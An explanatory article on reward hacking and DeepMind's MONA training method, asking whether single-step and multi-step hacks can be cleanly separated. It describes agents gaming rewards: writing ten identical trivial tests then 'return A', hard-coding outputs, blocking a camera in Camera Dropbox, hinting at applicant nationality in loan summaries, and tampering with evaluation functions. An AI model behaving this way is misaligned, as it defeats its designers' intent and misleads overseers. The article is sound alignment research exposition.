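# Is the line between single-step and multi-step reward hacking well defined?

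## The two definitions and four test cases

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score in training in a way its designers did not want. In January 2025 a group at Google DeepMind split it into two kinds, single-step and multi-step, and proposed a training method, MONA, that removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but not single-step ones. The method's value therefore depends on the line between the two kinds, which is not obvious, especially for language models that may write thousands of words of reasoning before they act.

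### Rewards, policies and returns

The setting is reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent observes the current state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number. Training adjusts the agent's policy, usually written π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

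An episode is one full attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the last reward. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here T is the number of rewards, and the goal of training is a policy that maximizes expected return. Many formal treatments, such as *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is the sum above.

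When the agent is a language model, the model is the policy. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the next token as the action and the text so far as the state. A turn is a much larger unit, consisting of one complete model response, including its reasoning, up to the next input from outside. An agent that writes a program, reads the error message and writes a corrected program has taken two turns and produced perhaps several thousand tokens.

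Training also has to assign each earlier token, turn or action a share of the reward, called its credit. Ordinary RL gives each action credit for all later rewards in the episode, so it can reinforce a chess opening that leads to a win forty moves later, even though the opening earned no reward when the agent played it.

Reward hacking arises because rewards are proxies. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists familiar examples, such as user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. An agent that raises the proxy without achieving the intended result still gets the reward. In an early and much-cited example, a simulated boat circled endlessly to collect power-ups and never finished its race. Rogero also finds that the exploits researchers now observe take more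 steps, and more complex ones, than earlier exploits did, so the distinction between one step and several has become more pressing since 2025.

### MONA in outline

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Myopic optimization credits each step only with its own reward, whereas ordinary RL also credits it with later rewards. On its own, this would give the agent no reason to do groundwork, because the benefits come later. So a human or automated overseer also approves steps in advance, by judging how useful each one looks for the rest of the task and adding that judgement to the step's reward. The overseer must not base the judgement on what happened afterwards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose individual steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

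Suppose an agent's first action weakens a check and its second action exploits the weakness. Ordinary RL gives the first action credit for the reward from the second, so it reinforces both. Under MONA, the first action gets credit only for its own immediate reward and the overseer's rating of it at the time. If the overseer sees no point in weakening the check, the agent has no incentive to learn to do it, even if nobody detects the exploit.

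The argument fails when the whole exploit fits inside one step, because cutting that step off from later rewards leaves its own reward intact. Farquhar and colleagues say this explicitly and give the example of sycophancy, where a chatbot tells a user what the user wants to hear and earns a good rating for that response. They also claim only to remove an incentive. A model could still carry out a multi-step hack for reasons that did not come from its RL training.

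MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post on the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah justify accepting this limitation with two assumptions: single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences, and single-step hacks are typically less dangerous. A single action leaves fewer options for tampering with sensors or evaluations. A sequence can also lead into situations that no human has seen before, where nobody knows what a good action looks like. Both assumptions are plausible for small steps, but much less so for a step that contains a day's work.

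MONA has a large effect in environments with clearly marked steps. In one of the paper's environments, a small grid, an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-checked the released data and found that the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases under ordinary RL and in 0.0% under MONA. These figures support the claim that MONA removes multi-step hacks, provided there is a way to tell which hacks are multi-step.

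### What the definitions say

In the paper's definition, single-step reward hacking occurs when "a policy takes an undesired action but receives a high reward". Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired strategy that spans several steps and earns a high return, where two or more of those steps were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient for the overall return". According to a footnote, a step is bounded by "a reward or a response from the environment which the ...".

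The footnote thus allows two kinds of boundary between steps. A reward boundary falls where the agent receives a reward. A response boundary falls where the agent receives something from outside, such as a program's output, that it can take into account in what it does next. The two often coincide, but they don't have to. For example, an agent can run forty commands, read forty outputs and receive one reward at the end.

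The footnote is about boundaries, and anyone with a log of the episode can apply it by marking each reward and each response. A log isn't enough to apply the definition, which depends on whether a step was necessary. That depends on what the return would have been if the agent had acted differently at that point, and "differently" could mean doing nothing, doing honest work or trying another cheat.

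Either definition can be met without the other. An agent that works honestly for nine turns and cheats in the tenth has crossed many boundaries, but no two of its steps combined to produce the cheat. Conversely, two passages of one long response can depend on each other completely without any boundary between them. This matters for MONA in particular because it is motivated by a worry about steps that work together, but it stops credit from travelling backwards at boundaries. If no boundary falls between the parts of an exploit that work together, MONA cannot stop credit from passing between them.

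The wording also has two smaller problems. First, the single-step definition does not exclude multi-step hacks, since the last action of a multi-step hack is often itself undesired and well rewarded. Most readers will assume the two categories are separate, and Farquhar and colleagues probably intended this but did not quite say so. Second, the single-step definition uses the reward for one action, while the multi-step definition uses the return for the whole episode.

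In the same footnote, the authors hypothesise that a sequence of steps is harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length because of its branching possibilities. They concede that very long or consequential single steps are also hard to evaluate, and they leave the choice of step size to the system's designer. Other researchers have drawn a similar contrast informally. For example, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a reward through a sequence of intermediate actions from exploiting it through a single shortcut.

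### Test-driven Development

The paper's clearest example of the split is a coding environment called Test-driven Development. The agent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, and each episode has two turns. In the first turn, the agent reads a programming problem written in plain language and writes ten tests for it, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. In the second, it sees the problem and its own tests and writes the program.

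Each turn earns a reward. A separate, fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scores each test for validity (whether the input is permissible) and correctness (whether the output is right). A test with both properties gets 1 point, a test with only one gets 0.3, and the score for the set is the average. The score does not include coverage, meaning how much of the problem the tests probe. The reward for the program is the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character of code. For typical answers, this length penalty was between 0.2 and 1.0. The test-writing reward counts for a tenth as much as the program reward.

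Under this scheme, ten trivial tests can score as well as ten thorough ones, and they make the second turn easier. To measure what the agents had learned, Farquhar and colleagues ran the programs on high-quality tests not used in training. They trained ten agents with ordinary RL and ten with MONA, using the same rewards for both groups and a different random seed for each agent.

Agents trained with ordinary RL earned high returns but wrote bad programs. The MONA agents earned lower returns but did better on the separate tests. Both groups tried the exploit during training, so the MONA agents had not simply failed to find it.

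The change was gradual. After 300 to 400 training updates, both kinds of agent wrote reasonable code, but their tests were already diverging. Farquhar and colleagues print examples for a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word in a string. The ordinary-RL agent tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent's tests included whole sentences. After about 500 updates, the ordinary-RL agents were hacking openly. Asked to sort a list of numbers, one of them wrote the same test ten times, with the already sorted list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] as both input and expected output. Its program, `return A`, returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function.

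Once the tests are trivial, `return sorted(A)` also passes all ten. `return A` does better only because it is eight characters shorter, which adds 0.016 to the reward. Against tests with unsorted lists, `return A` would fail. So the trivial program clearly needs the trivial tests to succeed, but it is necessary for the overall return only if a difference of 0.016 counts. The gain from the exploit would be much larger on harder problems, where the agent might fail to write a correct program at all.

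The same environment contains a hack that Farquhar and colleagues classify as single-step. In the second turn, the agent can write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output without solving the problem. This hack doesn't depend on the first turn, because it works on good tests as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues report that their agent did this in some cases, with a long chain of if-else branches, but that the length penalty made it a poor strategy. Ten branches of, say, forty characters each would reduce the reward by 0.8, most of what the agent gets for passing every test.

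Later in training, the ordinary-RL agents consistently wrote the same test ten times in the first turn, then wrote a program that returned a constant in the second. This program is hard-coded, much like the if-else chain, but it stores one answer instead of ten. It is part of a multi-step hack because the agent made the hard-coding easier one turn earlier by repeating the test. A setup action is an earlier action like this one, which makes a later exploit possible or increases its reward. The reward from the exploit is the setup action's payoff.

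Test-driven Development is a favourable setting for the split in one respect, because both kinds of boundary fall in the same place. Each turn ends with a reward, and new input arrives between turns. The prompts also told the model to output only a code block, with no reasoning, so nobody had to decide whether a long stretch of reasoning was one step or many. They told it to act as a "bad programmer" as well, so that training had room to improve it, and Farquhar and colleagues think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

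### Four test cases

Examples from agents outside such an environment are messier, so the four cases below are deliberately simplified. Each varies where the rewards occur or how the parts of the exploit depend on each other. A usable criterion for separating single-step from multi-step hacking should clearly classify all four.

1. The agent writes ten trivial tests in one turn and trivial code that passes them in the next. Each turn earns its own reward.
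2. The agent writes the same tests and the same code, word for word, in a single response. Nothing arrives from outside in between, and one reward follows at the end.
3. A task runs for ten turns. In the first turn the agent changes a setting that makes the final check pass, whatever the state of the work. It then works normally for the other nine turns and receives one reward at the end.
4. The agent cheats in two separate turns, each with its own reward. The cheats are unrelated, and each adds 0.5 to the return.

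Case 1 is the exploit from Test-driven Development, which the paper describes as multi-step. Case 2 keeps the same text but removes the boundary, so any change in classification is due to the boundary alone. The arrangement in case 2 is common, because training from human feedback often treats a whole response as one action with one reward, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the bandit view.

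Case 3 has an outcome-only reward, given once at the end of the episode. The setup action comes nine turns before the reward, and everything in between is honest work. Tampering of this general kind is a concern with current agents. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that require a series of tool operations, and the available shortcuts included tampering with functions relevant to the evaluation.

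Case 4 tests the phrase "overall return". The two cheats together yield a return of 1.0. Both are necessary for that total and neither is sufficient, so on a literal reading the pair is one multi-step hack. But if the agent dropped either cheat, the other would still yield the same reward, and most people would describe them as two single-step hacks in the same episode.

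## What counts as one step when a response contains long reasoning

Whether case 2 is a multi-step hack like case 1 depends on what counts as a step. This is less obvious for current agents than in Test-driven Development, because they reason at length, call tools partway through and run for dozens of turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit in language models, cites a software-engineering setup whose agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Such an attempt is one step if the unit is the whole attempt, about 64 if it is a turn, and up to about 131,000 if it is a token.

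### Five units in use

Researchers usually describe this kind of training as a Markov decision process (MDP), a formal model with states, actions, transitions between states, and rewards. The same attempt at a task becomes a different MDP depending on which of the units below counts as one step.

| Unit | State | Action | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The prompt and all the text so far | The next token | The token joins the text |
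| Reasoning segment | The prompt and all earlier segments | One passage of reasoning | The passage joins the text |
| Turn | The exchange so far, including the latest input | One complete response | New input arrives, such as a message or a tool's output |
| Interaction chunk | The history up to the last contact with the environment | All the text up to the next tool call or the end of the task | The tool runs and its result joins the history |
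| Episode | The first prompt | Everything the agent writes during the attempt | None, because the attempt is over |

The token is the smallest unit and still a very common one. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) assigns every token a reward of zero except the last, which earns the reward for the whole response. While the model is writing, the next state is the old text plus the new token. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Turn-PPO* that when an agent uses tools, most transitions still add a single token, but a few add an entire block of tool output.

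*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) treats each segment of reasoning as a step, in what it calls a Thought MDP. The prompt tells the model to mark the end of each thought, and only the final answer earns a reward. When an attempt fails, the model identifies the first thought that went wrong, and training samples new continuations from just before it. Other researchers divide reasoning at points that human annotators or a judge model choose, after a fixed number of tokens, or where the model is uncertain about what comes next. The same reasoning can therefore contain very different numbers of segments, depending on the method.

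For agents that use tools, several groups prefer to count each turn as one step. Li and colleagues treat the whole history, including the latest tool output, as the state and the full response as the action. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) models each turn as a separate virtual agent and updates the last turn first. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) combines turns with tokens. Because an environment runs a command only once it is complete, the paper assigns each turn's reward to the token that ends the turn and zero to all other tokens.

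*Let It Flow* (2025), a report on an agent model called ROME, uses the interaction chunk as its unit. A typical chunk contains reasoning followed by a correctly formatted tool call, and ends when the tool runs. The ROME team considered tokens too small because the vast majority have no effect outside the model, and whole attempts too large because they mix many rounds of decisions. A chunk usually coincides with a turn, since both end when something arrives from outside. The separate term is useful when a model calls a tool partway through an answer and then continues, because many people would still call that one response.

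Some widely used algorithms assign credit only to the episode as a whole. GRPO, for example, samples several attempts at the same task, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. Zhang notes that in long tasks, a single wrong tool call in turn 3 therefore receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

### How the count can change while training stays the same

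One might expect 5,000 small actions to train a model differently from one large action. In the simplest kind of training, they don't. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Its log-probability is therefore a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_n | x, y₁, …, y_{n−1})

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and y₁ to y_n are its tokens. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, samples a response from the current model and then adjusts the parameters to make that response more likely, in proportion to its reward R. If the response is one action, the update is:

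R · ∇ log π(y | x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so as to raise the quantity that follows it. If each token is an action, each one gets credit for all the rewards from that point on, and the update is:

G₁ · ∇ log π(y₁ | x) + … + G_n · ∇ log π(y_n | x, y₁, …, y_{n−1})

G_t is the sum of the rewards from token t onwards. If the only reward is an undiscounted R at the end, every G_t equals R. R can then move outside the sum, leaving the gradient of the whole response's log-probability. The token-level and whole-response updates are therefore identical for every sampled response. Subtracting a baseline, such as GRPO's group average, doesn't change this if every token has the same baseline.

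In Case 2, suppose the model writes trivial tests with probability 0.2 and then adds the trivial code with probability 0.5, so the whole response has probability 0.1. If the response earns a reward of 1 against a group average of 0.4, the update has a weight of 0.6. If the response is treated as one action, the update raises its log-probability, log 0.1, with weight 0.6. If it is treated as two actions, the update raises the log-probabilities of the tests and the code, log 0.2 and log 0.5, each with weight 0.6. Since log 0.2 + log 0.5 = log 0.1, the parameters change in the same way. The update gives the tests full credit for the reward that the code collects, whether or not they are counted as a separate step.

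The same reasoning applies to an episode with tools. The probability of the episode then also includes the probabilities of the tools' outputs, but these don't depend on the model's parameters, so they add nothing to the gradient. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about transitions in token generation. An agent's 64 turns can therefore be counted as one action, 64 actions or many thousands without changing the update.

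Researchers move easily between the two views. For example, *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents both the token-level and response-level MDPs, derives its training algorithm for whole responses, and then implements it token by token.

### What makes the unit matter

The equality needs several conditions, and most practical algorithms break at least one of them.

Discounting is the simplest case. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, the first of 5,000 tokens gets only 0.7% of the credit for a reward at the end. If the whole response is one action, every token gets full credit. *Let It Flow* gives this fading as a reason to discount by chunk instead. At 0.99 per chunk, the first of 64 chunks still gets about 53% of the credit, while the same factor applied per token over thousands of tokens would give the first token practically none. According to *A First-Principles Derivation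 of LLM Policy Optimization*, several implementations use a factor slightly below 1 to estimate each token's credit even when the final reward is undiscounted. Hu and colleagues prove that REINFORCE with group averages gives an unbiased gradient only without discounting.

The equality also fails when credit depends on learned value estimates. Many algorithms train a second model, called a critic, to predict how much reward is still to come. In a simple version, an action's credit is how much the prediction rises after it. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 before the tests in case 2 and 0.8 after them, and the response then earns 1. The tests get credit of 0.5 and the code gets 0.2 if they are separate actions, but both get 0.7 if they are one action. If the critic were perfect, the difference would average out over many samples, but real critics make errors. Li and colleagues argue that the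 uneven transitions between tokens make a token-level critic harder to train. Their turn-level version did better on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

Developers often penalise the model at each token for drifting from a reference model, usually the one it started as. In REINFORCE++, one of the algorithms that Liu and colleagues describe, a token's return is the final reward minus the penalties from that token onwards, so an early token's return includes penalties that a later token's return leaves out. If the response were one action, every token's return would include all the penalties. The two versions give the same update on average, because a token can't change the penalties on text before it, but individual updates differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that many GRPO implementations put the penalty directly into the training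 objective instead of the reward.

Most current algorithms also limit how much an update can change an action's probability, and the effect of this limit depends on whether the action is a token or the whole response. Li and colleagues show that the change for a whole turn is the product of the changes for its tokens. If each of 5,000 tokens becomes 0.01% more likely, the whole response becomes about 65% more likely. A 20% limit would stop this update if the response were the action, but it would not affect any single token. Some algorithms avoid this by averaging the change over the tokens.

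Developers choose to train an agent at the token level or the turn level based on what makes training stable and efficient, so that choice is weak evidence about whether a hack the agent learned was multi-step.

MONA can't work without a decision on where one step ends and the next begins. Its myopic optimization amounts to a discount factor of zero between steps, but it needs full credit within each step. In Test-driven Development, Farquhar and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens of output per action, and the reward for an action had to reach its earliest tokens for the model to learn how to begin. If each token were a step, only the last token would get the reward, and an overseer would have to rate all the others one by one.

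### Private reasoning lies inside the step

Under the rule in the paper's footnote, a step ends at a reward or at a response the policy could condition on, so the boundary doesn't depend on how developers set up the MDP. One technical objection is that every token would seem to end a step in a token-level MDP, because the environment returns a new state after each token and the policy conditions on it. But that state contains only the old text and the token the model just produced. Farquhar and colleagues clearly don't mean for each token to count as a step, given how many tokens they allow in one action.

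On the natural reading, then, private reasoning is part of the step, however long it is. Zhang puts the typical length of reasoning at about 500 tokens for easy mathematics problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. The segments that Samanta and colleagues use are not separate steps in the footnote's sense, because no reward or outside input arrives between them.

A model can plan a whole exploit in that space. In case 2, it might list honest tests, notice that simpler ones would make the code easier, consider whether a grader would object, drop two other schemes and settle on ten copies of one test. Each thought depends on the ones before it, and a person who spent an afternoon on them would probably count several steps. Under the footnote's rule they are one step, so MONA leaves the incentive for the exploit in place. Scoring only the final code doesn't help,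 because the reasoning comes earlier in the same response and training credits it with the code's reward.

A designer can put a boundary into the reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues do something close to this in their Loan Application environment, where the agent first summarises a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based on the summary alone. In this synthetic data, using nationality increases the reward. A model could do both parts in one response, but separating them and rewarding each one made the summary its own step. Agents trained with ordinary RL learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary and to use the hint in their decision, while agents trained with MONA did not.

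A tool call in the middle of reasoning also starts a new step once the model reads the result, even if the model continues the same line of thought. Suppose in case 2 the model writes its trivial tests, runs a syntax checker on them, reads the result and then writes the code. The tests and the code now belong to different steps, although the reward still comes only at the end. Wang and Ammanabrolu complain that some researchers call a single question with tool use "multi-turn", and they reserve the term for real interaction with an environment. The footnote's rule doesn't make this distinction, so a calculator's answer ends a step just as a website's reply does.

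This gives the agent some control over where its steps begin and end. If training cut off credit at every tool result, the final reward would reach the tests only when the agent skipped the syntax checker. In principle, training could then favour exploits that avoid tool calls, because those exploits would stay inside one step.

### Hard cases for the response boundary

Suppose an agent writes a script that runs fifty commands, then executes it with one tool call. The outputs of the individual commands go to the script, and the model receives only what the script returns at the end. The script is one step because the model couldn't condition its actions on anything in between. The same fifty commands sent one at a time would be fifty steps, even if they changed the same files in the same way.

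The difference is smaller if the script has branches. It might run the tests, edit the code if they fail, run them again and edit the test file if they still fail. The agent has then decided in advance how to react to each output. The script can therefore branch as much as a sequence of separate steps, since fifty two-way branches in a row allow more than a quadrillion paths. An overseer can still read the script before it runs, which isn't possible with decisions the agent hasn't made yet. It is unclear how the rule applies if the script starts a second copy of the model and lets it react to each output. The copy has the same parameters, so in one sense the policy does condition on all fifty responses.

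Parallel tool calls are easier to count. If an agent sends ten calls in one response, it has committed to all ten before any result arrives, so they belong to one step, even if one call disables a check that another runs. If the software returns the results one at a time and the model can react to each, those reactions belong to new steps, but the original ten calls are still one step. A log of such an episode has to record when each result reached the model, as well as when the tool produced it.

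A response that the model could have predicted is harder to classify. Suppose the syntax checker reports no errors 99% of the time. On a literal reading, its report still ends a step, because the model could have reacted to an error. But the report provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average, and in most episodes the model would have written the same code without it. Counting only surprising responses would require a threshold for surprise, and it would make the number of steps depend on which model was acting. A more capable model predicts more of what its tools will return, so it would take fewer steps than a weaker model in an episode with an identical log.

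Ignoring predictable responses would also be a problem for the paper's own example, Test-driven Development. After some training, an agent in that environment could predict nearly all of its second prompt, which mostly repeats the problem and the agent's own tests. If predictable input didn't count, only the reward for the tests would separate the two turns. The literal reading is therefore better, despite its odd results.

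An extreme version is a tool that always returns "OK". Strictly speaking, its response creates no boundary, because a policy can't condition on something that never varies. Someone marking responses in a log would probably still mark one. The question hardly matters for training, because developers can stop credit at any point in the text, whether or not information arrives there. If they stopped it at the "OK" between the tests and the code, the tests would no longer get credit for the code's reward. Whether the response carries information does matter to an overseer. An empty response adds no branches, so the two passages around it are no harder to evaluate than one passage of the same total length.

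### Fewer decisions in the same task

Some recent methods change the number of decisions on purpose. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Act More, Decide Less*, train agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household, and ScienceWorld, a virtual laboratory. Such an agent normally takes one action, such as opening a drawer, reads the result and then decides what to do next. With action chunking, it writes several actions at once, and a program carries them out in order without going back to the model. The sequence stops early only if one of the actions is invalid. (An action chunk differs from an interaction chunk, which is the text between two contacts with the environment.)

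The rooms, goals and final reward stayed the same, but the number of decisions fell by between 7.4% and 78.9%, and success rates improved. With the largest reduction, a task that took fifty decisions would take about eleven. An exploit that needs two actions in the household changes from multi-step to single-step if the agent sends both actions together.

Sending five actions together changes more than relabelling 5,000 tokens as one response does. The agent can't use the result of the first action to choose the second, so its behaviour may change along with the number of steps. The credit also changes, because Yang and colleagues discount the final reward by the number of model calls still to come.

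They also found that ordinary RL is bad at deciding how long an action chunk should be. Agents that were free to choose either went back to single actions or committed to sequences so long that they failed the task. The final reward contained no information about where each chunk should end. Yang and colleagues solved this by dividing successful attempts into short routines and training the agent on the divisions. In such a system, the agent therefore learns how long a step is, and that length can change during training.

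A step boundary that depends on outside responses changes with how many actions the agent sends at once, but not with how the model encodes its text. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference*, count every generated token as a decision and then replace common, predictable phrases with single new tokens. On a question-answering benchmark, this cut one model's action tokens by 27.1% without reducing its success rate. The agent makes fewer decisions by their count, but under the footnote's rule the number of steps stays the same as long as the agent calls the same tools and reads the same results.

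Rohin Shah, senior author on the MONA paper, has suggested even larger steps. Asked how MONA might apply to a computer-using agent, he said that if an action were as small as a single click, he would consider steps of perhaps 100 actions. An agent clicking through a website normally sees the screen change after each click and can react to it, so 100 clicks would be about 100 steps under the footnote's rule. Shah's suggestion fits that rule only if the agent chooses all 100 clicks in advance, as in action chunking. Otherwise, the step is the stretch of behaviour over which training carries credit.

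Farquhar and colleagues use a unit of this second kind in an experiment they left out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each of which could last any number of rounds. Every bid from the opponent was a response that an agent could condition on, so each round was at least one step by the footnote's rule. But the MONA agents' unit of training was the whole auction. This unit matched the reward, which depended on how far below its limit an agent had won.

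## Where the reward falls and how far training carries it back

A developer who has fixed the boundaries between steps can sort hacks fairly precisely. A hack is multi-step if training can reinforce it only by carrying credit back across a boundary. If each undesired action earns enough reward within its own step, myopic training can reinforce it too, and the hack is single-step. This criterion suits MONA, which works by stopping credit at boundaries. The classification depends on where in the episode the rewards fall and how far back training carries them.

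### The term that MONA removes

In Test-driven Development, let s₁ be the first prompt, a₁ the tests and r₁ their reward. Let s₂ be the second prompt, a₂ the program and r₂ its reward. With REINFORCE, the update from one episode of ordinary RL is:

(r₁ + r₂) · ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + r₂ · ∇ log π(a₂ | s₂)

The tests get credit for both rewards because both came after them. The program gets credit only for its own. Under MONA, the tests lose their share of the second reward:

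r₁ · ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + r₂ · ∇ log π(a₂ | s₂)

Subtracting the second update from the first leaves a single term:

r₂ · ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁)

This is the only term that makes a set of tests more likely because the program then scored well. Farquhar and colleagues treated the test score as a form of approval, so r₁ is the same in both updates. They implemented MONA by cutting each recorded episode into one-step episodes and running the usual policy-gradient update on those. Their actual updates also involved a learned value estimator and some proprietary details, so the formulas above are simplified.

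On average, the extra term affects the update only if the choice of tests changes the expected program score. Suppose the model writes trivial tests with probability p and thorough tests otherwise, and a single parameter (the log-odds of trivial tests) controls p. The expected update to that parameter is p(1 − p) times the difference in expected credit between trivial and thorough tests. For example, suppose p is 0.2, both kinds of test earn 0.1, and the program averages 0.9 after trivial tests and 0.5 after thorough ones. The expected update towards trivial tests is then 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.064 under ordinary RL and zero under MONA.

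MONA's push might not be exactly zero in practice, because thorough tests are harder to get right, and in the published examples both kinds of agent sometimes wrote down the wrong expected output. If mistakes lowered the average reward for thorough tests to 0.09, MONA would push towards trivial tests with a strength of 0.0016, about a fortieth of ordinary RL's push. Farquhar and colleagues concede in an appendix that a myopic agent can find the setup for a hack "by accident" if the setup itself happens to earn a high reward, but they consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for setups. Such a hack is single-step by the credit criterion, since training can reinforce each part separately, but it is still multi-step by the paper's written definition if both parts are necessary for the return.

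The Loan Application results fit the derivation well. The first reward was a penalty for mentioning nationality in the summary, and for both kinds of agent it stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The second reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, and an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. MONA agents scored close to that limit and ordinary-RL agents exceeded it. The first reward barely differed between summaries, so the pressure to hint at nationality must have come almost entirely from the extra term. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the ordinary-RL agents still hinted at it instead of stating it.

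Removing the term can also undo a hack an agent has already learned. When the same team started a Camera Dropbox agent from a policy that always hacked, MONA training removed the hack in about as many updates as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch.

A language model uses the same network to write the tests and the program, so an update that improves the program also changes how the model writes tests. This side effect could go in either direction, and MONA doesn't remove it.

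### Merging the two turns

Now suppose the model writes the tests and the program in a single response, as in case 2, and receives r₁ + r₂ at the end. Myopic training gives the response full credit for its own reward, which is now the whole return:

(r₁ + r₂) · ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + (r₁ + r₂) · ∇ log π(a₂ | s₁, a₁)

The first part is the same as in ordinary RL's update, so it includes the term that MONA removed. The second part has a new term, r₁ · ∇ log π(a₂ | s₁, a₁), which credits the program with the score for the tests. This term averages out to zero over many samples, for two reasons. The tests are finished before the model starts on the program, so nothing in the program can change their score, and the probabilities of all possible programs must sum to 1, so multiplying the program's gradient by a fixed score has no effect on average.

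Myopic training on the merged step therefore matches ordinary RL in expectation, with some added noise. In the numerical example, the push towards trivial tests returns to 0.064, so MONA offers no protection in case 2.

The argument relies on the second prompt containing only material the model wrote or already had. Test-driven Development comes close to meeting this condition, since the only new material in its second prompt is a set of fixed instructions, which could move to the first prompt. Merging the two turns would still make a small difference, because the environment passes on only the code block with the tests. A note the model wrote to itself outside that block would be lost between the turns but would remain visible in a merged response.

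Loan Application doesn't meet the assumption, because its second prompt withholds the application. Merging the turns would therefore change the task as well as how credit is assigned. The agent could still see the applicant's nationality when making the decision, so it could write a perfectly neutral summary, decide by nationality, and earn an average reward of 1.0 instead of 0.4.

Developers can train on two turns as one unit, as in the auction experiment, even when a tool's output arrives between the two actions. This restores the missing term.

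### Incentives as paths in a diagram

In Theorem 3.1, Farquhar and colleagues also describe MONA's effect without referring to gradients. The theorem uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are an agent's decisions, features of its environment and the quantities it tries to maximize, called utilities. Arrows show which nodes directly affect which others.

The theorem relies on the instrumental control incentive, a concept from *Agent Incentives* (2021). An agent has this incentive over a variable if it can increase its utility by influencing that variable. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes this as having both a need and a means to influence the variable. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of a man deciding whether to water his lawn. He has an instrumental control incentive over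 how green the grass is, but not over the weather, because his sprinkler can't affect the weather even though he would gain from controlling it. The test is whether the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through the variable to a utility.

Under ordinary RL, every later reward is a utility for the current action. Writing s_i for the state that action a_i produces, as the theorem does, there is a path to every later reward r_j:

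a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j

The agent therefore has a control incentive over every state and reward from that point on. Under MONA, the only utilities for a_i are its immediate reward and its approval, so the relevant paths are much shorter:

a_i → s_i → immediate reward

a_i → s_i → approval

The agent has an incentive to control the next state and these two rewards, but nothing later. Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorem does not rule out the agent misleading the overseer to gain approval.

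MONA leaves the causal arrows in the environment unchanged. In Test-driven Development, trivial tests make the program easier to write under either training method, but under MONA the program's score no longer counts as a utility for the decision about tests. If the two turns are merged, the whole return becomes the utility of a single decision. The theorem still holds, but there are no later states or rewards for it to exclude. Everitt and colleagues mention a related drawback, that modelling several decisions as one makes it impossible to tell which decision an incentive belongs to.

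These diagrams are better at ruling out incentives than at finding them. If there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path means only that an incentive would exist for some numbers that fit the diagram. In case 4, ordinary RL's diagram has a path from the first cheat to the second cheat's reward because the first cheat comes earlier in the episode, even though it has no actual effect on that reward. We therefore can't tell case 4 from case 1 using the diagram alone, but we can using the expected gradient.

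The theorem is also limited because it treats the rest of the training system as fixed. Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample from actor-critic training, where an actor model chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's only utility is the critic's score, so by the single-decision test it has no incentive to control the reward. But because the critic learns to predict reward, the actor ends up behaving as if it wanted reward. An overseer who learned to predict final scores could have the same effect on a MONA agent.

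### When the only reward comes at the end

Test-driven Development has a reward after each turn, but many developers train agents with an outcome-only reward, often using GRPO. In the usual version, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, the credit that all tokens in an attempt share is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

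In *DeepSeekMath*, each attempt was a single response of at most 1,024 tokens, so the shared advantage covered only one response. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to agents that act over many turns, so the shared advantage covers every turn in the attempt.

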